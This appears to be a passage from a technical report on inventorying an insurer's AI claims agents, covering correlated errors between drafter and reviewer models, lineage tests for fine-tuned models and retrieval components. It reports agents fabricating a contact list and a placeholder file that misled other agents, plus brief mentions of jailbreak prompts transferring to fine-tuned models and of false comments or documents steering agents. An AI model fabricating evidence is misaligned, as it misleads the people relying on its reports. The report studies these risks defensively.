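Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flawed payments. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the reviewers tend to miss the same payments, the figure is higher:

both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of payments that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same payments. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of payments.

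| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 may sound moderate, but it lets through more than five times as many flawed payments as unrelated misses would.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

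both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ between two yes-or-no events is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The share that both reviewers miss cannot exceed the better reviewer's miss rate. If one reviewer misses 10% and the other 5%, both miss 0.5% when their misses are unrelated, and at most 5% in any case.

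The formula for two reviewers also applies to the payment drafter and the reviewer if p₁ is the share of payments that the drafter gets wrong and p₂ is the share of those same errors that the reviewer would let through if they appeared on any claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested models that judged the same fixed statements, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Agents 5 and 6 could therefore fail together more often than two reviewers working side by side.

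### What experiments have found

Language models' wrong answers are not random. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found enough of a pattern in them to group models by the errors they shared.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, and its biggest dataset covered 349 models from a public leaderboard. According to Reid and colleagues, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

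Some pairs were much closer than that. On a separate set of tests with 71 models, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One was a version of the other that could also read images, so this was expected. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking these two models, so an inventory would have listed them as unrelated models from different producers.

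The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The insurer can't use it as ρ in the formula, because ρ depends on how often both models are wrong. A reviewer that can only approve or block a payment can miss an error only by approving it, so the insurer needs to know how often both models are wrong.

**Pairs within and across families.** Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ itself. They had 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families, judge true and false statements from five datasets. They recorded each model's verdict both from its text answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They counted the false statements that both models in a pair accepted.

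| Type of probe | Pairing | Correlation of errors | False statements that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes but barely changed the number of shared errors, which rose slightly with the logistic probe. Gorbett and colleagues explain that correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a drop of this size changed them by roughly one percentage point. The other half depended on each model's accuracy. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

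This is good evidence against choosing a reviewer by its family alone. It is weaker evidence about agents 5 and 6, because the drafter and the reviewer run on exactly the same model. They may have much more in common than the same-family pairs, which were different models, such as a small one and a large one. The comparison also used probes, whereas V's product returns an ordinary answer. With text answers, the average correlation was similar (0.25), but the pairs accepted more of the false statements (13.3%).

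In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They set aside the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together across models.

More capable models had more strongly correlated trades, while having the same provider made no statistically significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a provider effect. The capability result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. Both results suggest that correlation may be higher among today's best models than among the older models in these studies.

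A newer model can be safer than an older one even if its errors are more correlated. If two reviewers on the older model each miss 10% of flawed payments, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss the same 5.5% of flawed payments. If two reviewers on the newer model each miss only 2%, they will both miss the same 1.6%, even with a correlation of 0.8.

Ross and colleagues also give a formula that shows why adding more agents has limited value. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

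ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the first term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so even a very large group of such models would be worth about two independent ones. They cite a similar result by Kohli (2026), in which a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

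### Shared information can matter as much as a shared model

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. They ran it separately with each of two Claude models and a Gemini model. When the agents had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the model's share of the market grew.

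The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When the models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction, which had been 100% for all three models with harmless comments, fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

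Models from two producers failed in much the same way because they had read the same false comments. The claims system could fail similarly if a customer sends a forged invoice and every later agent sees only the document reader's summary of it. No choice of model will then help the reviewer notice the forgery.

The experiment also suggests that two agents on one model can make different errors if they have different information, since each model traded well or badly depending on what it had read. A payment reviewer on Model A that can open the original invoice and look up the policy limit may catch more of the drafter's errors than a reviewer on Model B that sees only a summary. The insurer should therefore find out what V's product receives with each payment before asking V to change the model, because sending the product more documents could be cheaper and more effective.

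### Whether to mix models

The argument for mixing models is that it tends to lower the correlation. The danger is that the second model is worse at the job. Suppose the payment reviewer misses 10% of flawed payments, and so does a second reviewer on the same model, with a correlation of 0.5. Moving the second reviewer to another model cuts the correlation to 0.2 but raises its miss rate:

| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
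|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Other model, somewhat weaker | 20% | 0.2 | 4.4% |
| Other model, much weaker | 30% | 0.2 | 5.7% |

In this example, the replacement is still an improvement if it misses twice as many errors, but not if it misses three times as many. The result would be less favourable if the correlation fell by only 0.1, as it did between families in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment.

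Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu (2024) showing that when similar models debate, they can settle on the majority view without examining it, so a misconception they share grows stronger. This is a reason to use different models in systems where agents hold discussions.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), however, found that mixing models did not keep conversations varied. In the main experiment, three copies of a model talked to one another for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. None of the thirteen remedies tested, which included combining models from different families, reliably widened the range of ideas. Most trials of these remedies lasted 200 rounds and had three repeats, so they could have missed a small benefit.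 The conversations also had no right answers, so the results are little help in judging whether the insurer's reviewer on Model B would catch an incorrect payment.

Agents built on different models can also fail together. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can weaken this kind of failure but not prevent it. We can't tell from this one case whether four copies of the same model would have done worse.

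Overall, the evidence supports giving a reviewer agent a different model when that model is about as good at the task. It doesn't support switching to a clearly weaker model just for variety, or assuming that agents on different models fail independently.

The insurer can also check payments without a language model. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a short guide for managers and regulators, recommends that checks use different methods where possible, such as human review and fixed rules. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment that exceeds the policy limit or fails to subtract the excess. The code can have its own faults, and it depends on the figures it receives, but it won't misread a policy the way Model A does.

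### Measuring shared errors

The inventory shows which pairs of agents are worth testing, and a joint-error test measures how often both agents in a pair fail together. Testing should start with the payment reviewer and the payment drafter, because the reviewer can release smaller payments without anyone else's approval.

The insurer can run the payment drafter on old claims for which people have already established the right amount. If the drafter gets 4% wrong, 10,000 claims will produce about 400 mistakes. The insurer then submits those flawed payments to V's product in a test account, along with 400 mistakes that staff made in the past. It also gives both sets to a trial reviewer on Model B. The (invented) results might be:

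| Reviewer | Missed, of the drafter's mistakes | Missed, of the staff's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| V's product, on Model A | 30% | 10% |
| Trial reviewer, on Model B | 12% | 12% |

A test that used only the staff's mistakes would have favoured V's product. But in the claims system the reviewer sees the drafter's mistakes, and V's product misses almost a third of them. The second row is there to rule out the possibility that the drafter's mistakes are harder to spot. If they were, the reviewer on Model B should have done worse on them too.

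Without such a comparison, a high correlation can be misleading. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and the other half are subtle. Two unrelated reviewers catch every obvious error, and each misses 20% of the subtle ones. Each then misses 10% of all errors, and both miss the same 2%, which gives a ρ of 0.11.

If the insurer is considering using both reviewers, it should also count the mistakes that both miss. Suppose V's product misses 120 of the drafter's 400 mistakes, the trial reviewer misses 48, and 28 of those 48 are mistakes that V's product also misses. Both then miss 7% of the mistakes, compared with the 3.6% expected if their misses were unrelated, and ρ is about 0.23. Adding the trial reviewer would still be worthwhile because it would cut the share of mistakes that get through from 30% to 7%.

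With 400 mistakes in the test, chance could move the 30% figure by four or five percentage points in either direction. With only 40, chance could move the figure by about fourteen points, and the insurer might not be able to tell the two reviewers apart.

The insurer may not have enough cases with known answers for some agents. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that doesn't require known answers. The tester gives two agents a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this payment is within the policy limit" and "this payment is above the policy limit", and asks about each statement separately. If both agents accept both statements, they have made the same error, even if the tester doesn't know which statement is false.

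The method finds only contradictions. If both agents confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on text answers. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors. A poor result is a reason to act, but a clean one does not prove the agents are safe. The insurer could use the method on the coverage analyst and the document reader, which it built, but V's product may not accept such questions.

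Once the system is running, people should check a random sample of the payments that the drafter and the reviewer agreed on. Many teams would send people only the disagreements, which would never reveal a mistake they both made. Gradient Institute staff also advise treating unanimous agreement on unusual or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign, so the sample should include extra claims like these.

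The fraud checker and the coverage analyst should also have their own smaller test, even though the query found that they use different base models. It would have found the same for the Google and Writer models.

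## Tracking fine-tuned models

The query for agents that share a base model works only if somebody has recorded where each model came from. The claims inventory still lists the origin as "unknown" for A-mini, which the document reader uses, and for H's model, which the policy searcher (agent 8) uses. The calculation of the insurer's dependence on P3 assumed that the insurer had traced H's model to P3's Model L. If H won't say where its model came from, the insurer would have to compare the models directly.

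### A hash identifies a file, not its ancestors

The insurer has H's file on its own servers, so it can compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash of the Model L file. If the hashes match, H uploaded an exact copy of L. If they don't, the insurer learns only that the files differ. Changing one weight out of several billion produces a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another file format. A mismatch therefore can't show whether H's file is a lightly fine-tuned copy of L or an unrelated model.

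The hash is still worth recording because it identifies the file that a statement or test result refers to. If H replaces the file on the hub next month, a finding about the old file may not hold for the new one. To establish the model's ancestry, the insurer needs either a test or a declaration from someone who knows it.

### Six ways to derive a model

| How someone made the model | What to list | Hash |
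|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the producer's servers | The fine-tuned model and its base | Unknown |
| Adding an adapter to a base model | The adapter and the base | One for each file |
| Retraining all the weights | The new model and its base | The new file's own |
| Merging several models | The merged model and every parent | The new file's own |
| Compressing a model | The compressed copy and the original | The new file's own |
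| Training on another model's outputs | The new model, its base and the model that wrote the outputs | The new file's own |

The inventory has P1's identifier for A-coverage, the coverage analyst's model, but no hash, so the insurer has to trust that the identifier still refers to the same weights. The model's ancestry is easy to record because the insurer ordered the fine-tuning. The insurer should also ask whether A-coverage will stop working when P1 retires the version of Model A it is based on.

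An adapter can't work without its base model. Listing the two separately is most useful when several agents use different adapters on the same base, because the records for those agents all link to one base entry. But developers can merge an adapter into the base model's weights and publish the result as a single file, which looks like a fully retrained model.

L-letters, the letter writer's model, is a fully retrained copy of L. Such a copy doesn't have to come with a record of the original model, but the configuration file stored with it sometimes names one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration of a public chatbot, with a line naming Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, presumably the model its developer started from. Anyone can edit that line, so it is evidence of the chatbot's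 origin but not proof.

A merge combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tuned versions of one base. If the publisher doesn't name the parents, the weights may still reveal them. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, present a tool that compares samples of a model's weights with samples from known models. A merged model's sample is roughly a weighted sum of its parents' samples:

merged sample ≈ α₁ × (sample of parent 1) + α₂ × (sample of parent 2) + …

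The tool looks for the best-fitting shares α, which add up to 1. For one public merge with a published recipe, it recovered the shares to within 0.011. It can only find parents that are among the candidates it tries.

Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This changes the hash but hardly changes the model. Bin Adil and Aamir measured how closely a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B matched other models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. When looking for shared models, the insurer should therefore treat a compressed copy as the original. The copy still needs its own entry, because someone other than the original producer may have made it.

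Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is the hardest case to trace. Suppose H took Model L and trained it on answers written by P1's Model A. The resulting weights derive from L alone, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that no examination of weights can detect A's contribution. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group counts models used for distillation as lineage, so A belongs in the entry, but under a separate relationship from L. H's model would keep running if P1 withdrew A, but if A tends to misread a certain kind of clause, H's model may have learned to do the same.

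### How often public models declare a base

Hugging Face, the largest public hub, listed 2.94 million models when Erfan, Ryan and Rahman collected records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). It has a field for the base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody checks the entry. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models named a parent in early 2025. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, so the share with missing lineage is smaller than the share that names no parent, but it is hard to tell by how much.

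Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that the developers of more than half didn't state how they had derived them, whether by fine-tuning, merging or another method. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from configuration files and tags. With these predictions, the number of chains in which they could trace the methods from model to model rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The predictions are useful for estimating the size of this documentation gap, but I wouldn't record them in an inventory as fact.

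When the base-model field is empty, the rest of the page may still name the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a program that searched the text of each page for model names, without access to the field. The correct base was among the names it found in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, and in almost all of those it was the first model mentioned. The method wouldn't help with H's page, which mentions no other model.

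Finding the parent may not be enough, since the parent may itself be a fine-tuned model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models. Based on its counts, about 21% of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent came from another fine-tuned model, and about 6% were at least three steps from the start of the chain. The longest chains ran to nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation.

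Documentation also gets sparser along the chain of derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". The inventory should therefore record every known step. If it lists only the immediate parent and that parent's page later disappears, the insurer may be unable to trace the model to its base.

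### Testing whether one model came from another

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that requires only the ability to send text to the models and read what comes back. It relies on the tendency of a fine-tuned model to go on answering much as its base would. To test whether H's model came from L, the insurer would:

1. Generate about 3,000 short random prompts that have no obvious next word. "To be or not to" is no use, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
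2. Send each prompt to both models and compare the first token (a word or part of a word) of their answers. The share of prompts on which the tokens match is μ.
3. Compare H's model in the same way with several control models, which do similar work to L but can't be ancestors of H's model. This gives a share μᵢ for each control.
4. Check whether μ exceeds each μᵢ by more than chance would explain.
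5. Conclude that H's model came from L only if L beats every control.

Step 4 uses a z-test, which compares two proportions:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Here T is the number of prompts and p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose H's model matches L on 57% of the prompts and the closest control on 41%. Then z is about 12, which would almost never happen by chance. If H had trained the model much more heavily, the match with L might have dropped to 42%, making z about 0.8, and the test would miss a real connection.

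Each extra control is another opportunity for a lucky result, so step 5 tightens the thresholds. With ten controls, the most significant comparison must have a p-value of at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. (The p-value is the chance of seeing such a large difference if there were no real one.)

The controls matter because a similarity score means little by itself. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

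Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. With fewer prompts, it missed more parents but made fewer false reports. The choice of controls mattered much more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and none of their developers was trying to disguise where a model came from.

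The format of the prompts can also make the test fail. Chat models usually receive text inside a template that marks whose turn it is, while many base models receive plain text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured how often the test by Nikolić and colleagues would rank a related pair of models above an unrelated pair. Guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.99 when every model received plain text, but only 0.46 when the suspected base models received plain text and many of the other models used chat templates.

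Zhang and colleagues' own test uses multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording matter less. It selects 40 questions that the suspected base model consistently and confidently gets wrong, with priority given to wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. It counts how often the model being checked picks the same wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs. But the tester needs the base model's score for each possible next token. The insurer can get those scores for L, which it can run on its own servers, but perhaps not for Model A.

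A false-positive rate of 1% may still be too high if the insurer has no particular base model in mind. If it tested 50 unrelated candidates and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 40%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for long lists. If any candidate stands out, the procedure moves the most similar one to a list of likely ancestors, then repeats the check until none of the rest stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. These ancestors were a parent and a grandparent, so the procedure may work less well on merged models.

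**Comparing the weights.** The insurer can get the weights of both models for agent 8, so it can compare them without asking any questions. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample a model with 7 billion parameters. In a test on 15 public models and eight possible bases, it chose the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the eight, and it reported no false matches. The test was small and used well-documented models, but I would start with this method for files the insurer already has.

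Even a clear match leaves some doubt about whether H's model was made from L. The two would also resemble each other if both came from an older P3 model, or if P3 had made L from H's model. Release dates can often rule out the second possibility.

A-mini is harder to test because the insurer can only send prompts to it through C. Zhang and colleagues also tried the test by Nikolić and colleagues with chat models as the bases, using chat templates for both the bases and other chat models. This setup is close to the insurer's situation with A and A-mini, and the test caught only about a third of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. A-mini could therefore easily be a descendant of A even if the test found no match. None of these tests would work on V's payment reviewer, because it only approves or blocks payments.

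### Which weaknesses a fine-tuned model inherits

Knowing that H's model came from L is most useful if H's model is likely to share L's faults, and some faults do carry over. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts designed to get past a base model's safety training worked best against models fine-tuned from that base. If researchers report such a flaw in L, the insurer should test agents 7 and 8 without waiting for a report that names their models.

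Fine-tuned models also inherit ordinary mistakes from their base models, and Zhang and colleagues' test depends on this. On 40 questions that Qwen-2.5-7B got wrong, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same wrong answer to 39. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers class as unrelated, gave the same wrong answer to 10. The researchers chose these questions to bring out the difference, so 39 out of 40 overstates what a typical fine-tuned model inherits. On 40 random questions, counting matching right answers as well as wrong ones, the fine-tuned version matched Qwen-2.5-7B on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21.

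There is less evidence about which weaknesses fade. Zhang and colleagues leave out questions on which the base model only slightly preferred its answer, because further training could easily change it. A mistake that L makes confidently should therefore last longer than a borderline one. Heavy retraining can also weaken a model's overall resemblance to its parent. In 7% to 11% of Nikolić and colleagues' cases, some other model resembled the fine-tuned model more closely than its true parent did. Defences aimed at a particular flaw can help too. Tan and colleagues built one that made the prompts they studied less successful.

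The insurer trained L-letters to write letters in the insurer's style. That training was unlikely to remove unrelated flaws the model already had, such as a tendency to misread dates, so the insurer should assume they remain until it has tested for them.

A fine-tuned model's licence can also conflict with its parent's. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. H may have labelled its model as free for any use although P3 never allowed that. Once the insurer has traced the model to L, it should read L's licence too.

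### When to add an entry and when to write "unknown"

A model needs its own entry if its weights differ at all from those of the models already listed. An adapter or a compressed copy therefore gets its own entry, even if it seems to behave the same. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so ten agents that run the same model with different prompts can share one entry.

What to write in the base-model field depends on the evidence:

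| Evidence | What to enter as the base model |
|---|---|
| The producer says it trained the model from scratch | None |
| The producer names the base, or the insurer has the training record | The base and its version |
| The weights clearly match one base | The base, with a note of the test and its date |
| Only a similar name or a match in answers | Unknown, with the suspected base in a note |
| A test that found no match | Unknown |

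A test that fails to find a parent model is never a reason to change "unknown" to "none", since even a good test misses some true parents. A-mini's parent therefore stays "unknown", with Model A in the note.

For H's model, the insurer can enter L if the weights match, but it still doesn't know what H did to L or what data H used. Friedman and Leiserson want organisations to record changes by unknown people or unknown processes explicitly as known unknowns. CycloneDX has a place for this in the `notes` field of the `pedigree` section:

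```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "H's model",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "H" },
  "supplier": { "name": "Public hub" },
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "L",
        "manufacturer": { "name": "P3" }
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Base found by comparing weights, 2 December 2026. Not confirmed by H. Version of L, training data and intermediate models unknown."
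  }
}
```

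## Recording retrieval components

H's model, which writes the policy searcher's answers, is the only model the inventory lists for that agent. Before it can answer, other software has to find the right clauses, and that software contains two more models.

### Following one question

Suppose a washing machine has flooded a customer's kitchen, and the coverage analyst asks the policy searcher whether the policy covers a burst hose. Some of the work happened before the question arrived. The insurer split its policy documents into passages of about 300 words. An embedding model, E, turned each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and an index stored the vectors. The rest happens now:

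1. The policy searcher sends the question to E, which returns a vector for it.
2. The index finds the 50 passages with the closest vectors.
3. A reranking model, R, scores each of those passages against the question, and the software keeps the best five.
4. If a clause refers to an outside rule, such as a plumbing standard, the agent searches the web.
5. H's model receives the five passages and any web results, and writes the answer.

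Each part needs an entry in the inventory:

| Part | What to record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | Source, snapshot, hash, access rules | 40,000 documents from the insurer's archive |
| Splitting rules | Passage length, overlap, whether titles are included | 300 words, no overlap, no titles |
| Embedding model | The same fields as for any other model | E, from a fourth producer, P4, on P4's servers |
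| Index | Software, search settings, the snapshot it came from | On the insurer's servers |
| Reranking model | The same fields as for any other model | R, made from P3's Model L, on the insurer's servers |
| Web search | Company, service, settings | A search company, ranking version unknown |

The splitting rules and search settings are worth recording because they change what the agent finds. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) embedded some stored passages a second time and compared the new vectors with the old ones. The similarity was 1 when the text was the same, but adding each passage's title lowered it to between 0.43 and 0.68 for longer passages. At its fastest setting, the search index found 72% of the passages that an exhaustive search would have returned, compared with 98% at a slower setting.

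The insurer can use the same comparison to check its inventory. If it embeds a dozen stored passages again with E and the new vectors don't match the stored ones, either E did not build the index or somebody prepared the text differently.

### The models that the agent list leaves out

P4 is not in the list of eight agents, so the removal test could not include it. If P4's servers fail, the policy searcher can't turn questions into vectors, even though H's model and the index run on the insurer's own machines. The coverage analyst then gets no clauses, so the system can only open claims and read documents.

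Hosts retire embedding models, as they do other models. Microsoft lists 15 April 2027 as the retirement date for OpenAI's `text-embedding-3-large`, `text-embedding-3-small` and `text-embedding-ada-002` on its cloud service. In 2026 OpenAI told developers by email that it would deprecate `text-embedding-3-small` later that year, then wrote again to say this was a mistake. Developers in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* had already begun to worry, and one said their company's products used the model.

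Replacing an embedding model normally means rebuilding the index, because vectors from two different models can't be compared. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) compared search results from versions 1 and 1.5 of the same model family and concluded that even different versions are incompatible in practice. The inventory should therefore record the embedding model's exact version, and the index entry should point to that record.

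*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to keep using the old index. One method translates the new model's vectors into the old model's format. In a typical upgrade, the old model found 94.7% as many relevant documents as the new one, while the best of five translation methods found 64% as many. Another method uses the old index to find candidate documents and embeds them with the new model as questions arrive. Its results were nearly as good as the new model's, but the insurer would still have to embed every document with the new model before retiring the old index. Searching the old index also requires the old embedding model, so this method would not work if P4 had already withdrawn E.

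*Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) gives more reason to think a full rebuild can be avoided, but its evidence is a pilot on synthetic data.

A rebuild would be cheap for the insurer. If its 40,000 documents average 5,000 tokens each, they contain 200 million tokens. Embedding them would cost $4 at $0.02 per million tokens, the price that *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives for OpenAI's smaller model. Embedding a much larger collection, of 138 million documents, took more than ten hours on eight high-end processors. Choosing a replacement and testing it on old claims would take the insurer much longer than embedding its documents. The insurer also needs to have kept the original documents and the rules for splitting them.

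Some companies sell the whole retrieval process as one service. Google's *Embeddings* page, for example, describes File Search, a managed product for customers who don't want to build their own retrieval system. If an agent uses such a service, the inventory should list it as a provider and mark as unknown any models inside it that the provider doesn't name.

### How the published lists treat retrieval

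The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote its dataset elements for data used during a model's life cycle, for example in pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The insurer's policy documents don't fit this well, because they belong to the system rather than to any model. The insurer could replace H's model and keep the same documents.

The G7 list mentions databases only as an example of a system component, and web grounding (looking things up online to support an answer) only as an example of data flow. An organisation could therefore follow the list and record its whole policy archive as "database". It would do better to use the dataset elements for provenance, sensitivity and licence, which suit a document collection well. The hash element is harder to apply because the G7 example is a hash of "the dataset file", and the archive has 40,000 files that keep changing.

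Friedman and Leiserson explicitly include data used for retrieval and grounding. They warn that a collection of documents in a shared repository can be hard to hash, and suggest a time-stamped release identifier for data that changes often. They don't specify how to produce the hash or the identifier.

### Identifying a document collection

A short nightly program can do both:

1. Compute a hash of every document.
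2. Write one line for each document, with its identifier and its hash, and sort the lines by identifier.
3. Compute a hash of the sorted list. This is the collection hash.
4. Save the list and any new or changed documents under a dated name, such as `policies-2026-12-04`.

Sorting matters because the same lines in a different order would give a different hash. The inventory needs only the dated name and the collection hash, along with the source and the access rules:

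```json
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "policy-documents",
  "name": "Policy documents",
  "version": "policies-2026-12-04",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "insurer:collection-hash", "value": "sha256:7d1f...e09a" },
    { "name": "insurer:source", "value": "Policy archive, approved wordings" },
    { "name": "insurer:can-read", "value": "agent-8" },
    { "name": "insurer:can-change", "value": "Underwriting staff" }
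  ]
}
```

The access rules cover who can read the collection and who can change it. Two agents with different reading rights can get different passages from the same snapshot, and anyone who can add a document can influence every agent that searches the collection. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) likewise records a reference to each training dataset and its access conditions.

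They also combine the hashes of a job's outputs in a tree, and the insurer could do the same with its documents. The program would hash the document hashes in pairs, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one value remained. In a dispute, the insurer could then prove that a particular policy was in the snapshot by disclosing about 16 hashes instead of a list of 40,000.

The index needs its own snapshot name because it can be older than the archive. If the insurer rebuilds the index every Sunday, the policy searcher will still retrieve last Sunday's wording on Friday, even if the archive has changed since.

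A hash can show that a document has changed, but it can't recover the old text. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) archived the exact PDFs it used because the public copies could change. An outside document may be unavailable by the time somebody needs it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tried to save 87 official medical pages automatically and succeeded with 39. The other sites blocked the program or were unavailable.

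### How quickly a snapshot goes out of date

If a share d of the documents, chosen at random, changes each day, the share that has changed at least once after t days is:

changed = 1 − (1 − d)ᵗ

With d at 1%, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% after 30 days. The collection hash is even more sensitive, because it changes whenever any document does. Comparing hashes shows whether two snapshots differ, but the saved lists are needed to measure by how much.

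An answer usually draws on several documents, so it goes out of date faster than any one of them. If the policy searcher uses passages from five documents, the chance that at least one has changed is 30% after a week and 78% after 30 days (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). These figures assume all documents are equally likely to change. If the same 400 price lists change every day and nothing else does, only 1% of the collection will have changed after a month.

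Some data changes too fast for a nightly snapshot. *LiveSearch* (2026), which tested agents on questions about live financial data, reports that the correct answer to 70% of the questions changed over three days.

### What to log instead

A snapshot can't cover the web. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) points out that the same query can return different text, rankings and websites on different days, because pages change and the search company can update its software without notice. The inventory can record the company and the settings, but usually has to list the ranking version as unknown. *VistaHop* (2026) dealt with this by recording the search provider, the query, and each result's rank, address, title, excerpt and time. *SciHazard* (2026) saved each full response under a hash of the query, settings and date filter, so that anyone could repeat a test with identical results. The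 insurer should also save responses as evidence, but shouldn't reuse old ones for new claims.

An agent's memory is also hard to list, because the agent may add to it several times during one claim. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes how a false fact, once in memory, keeps coming back in later turns as if it were evidence. The inventory should record that the memory exists, which agents can write to it and how long it lasts, and a log should record its contents.

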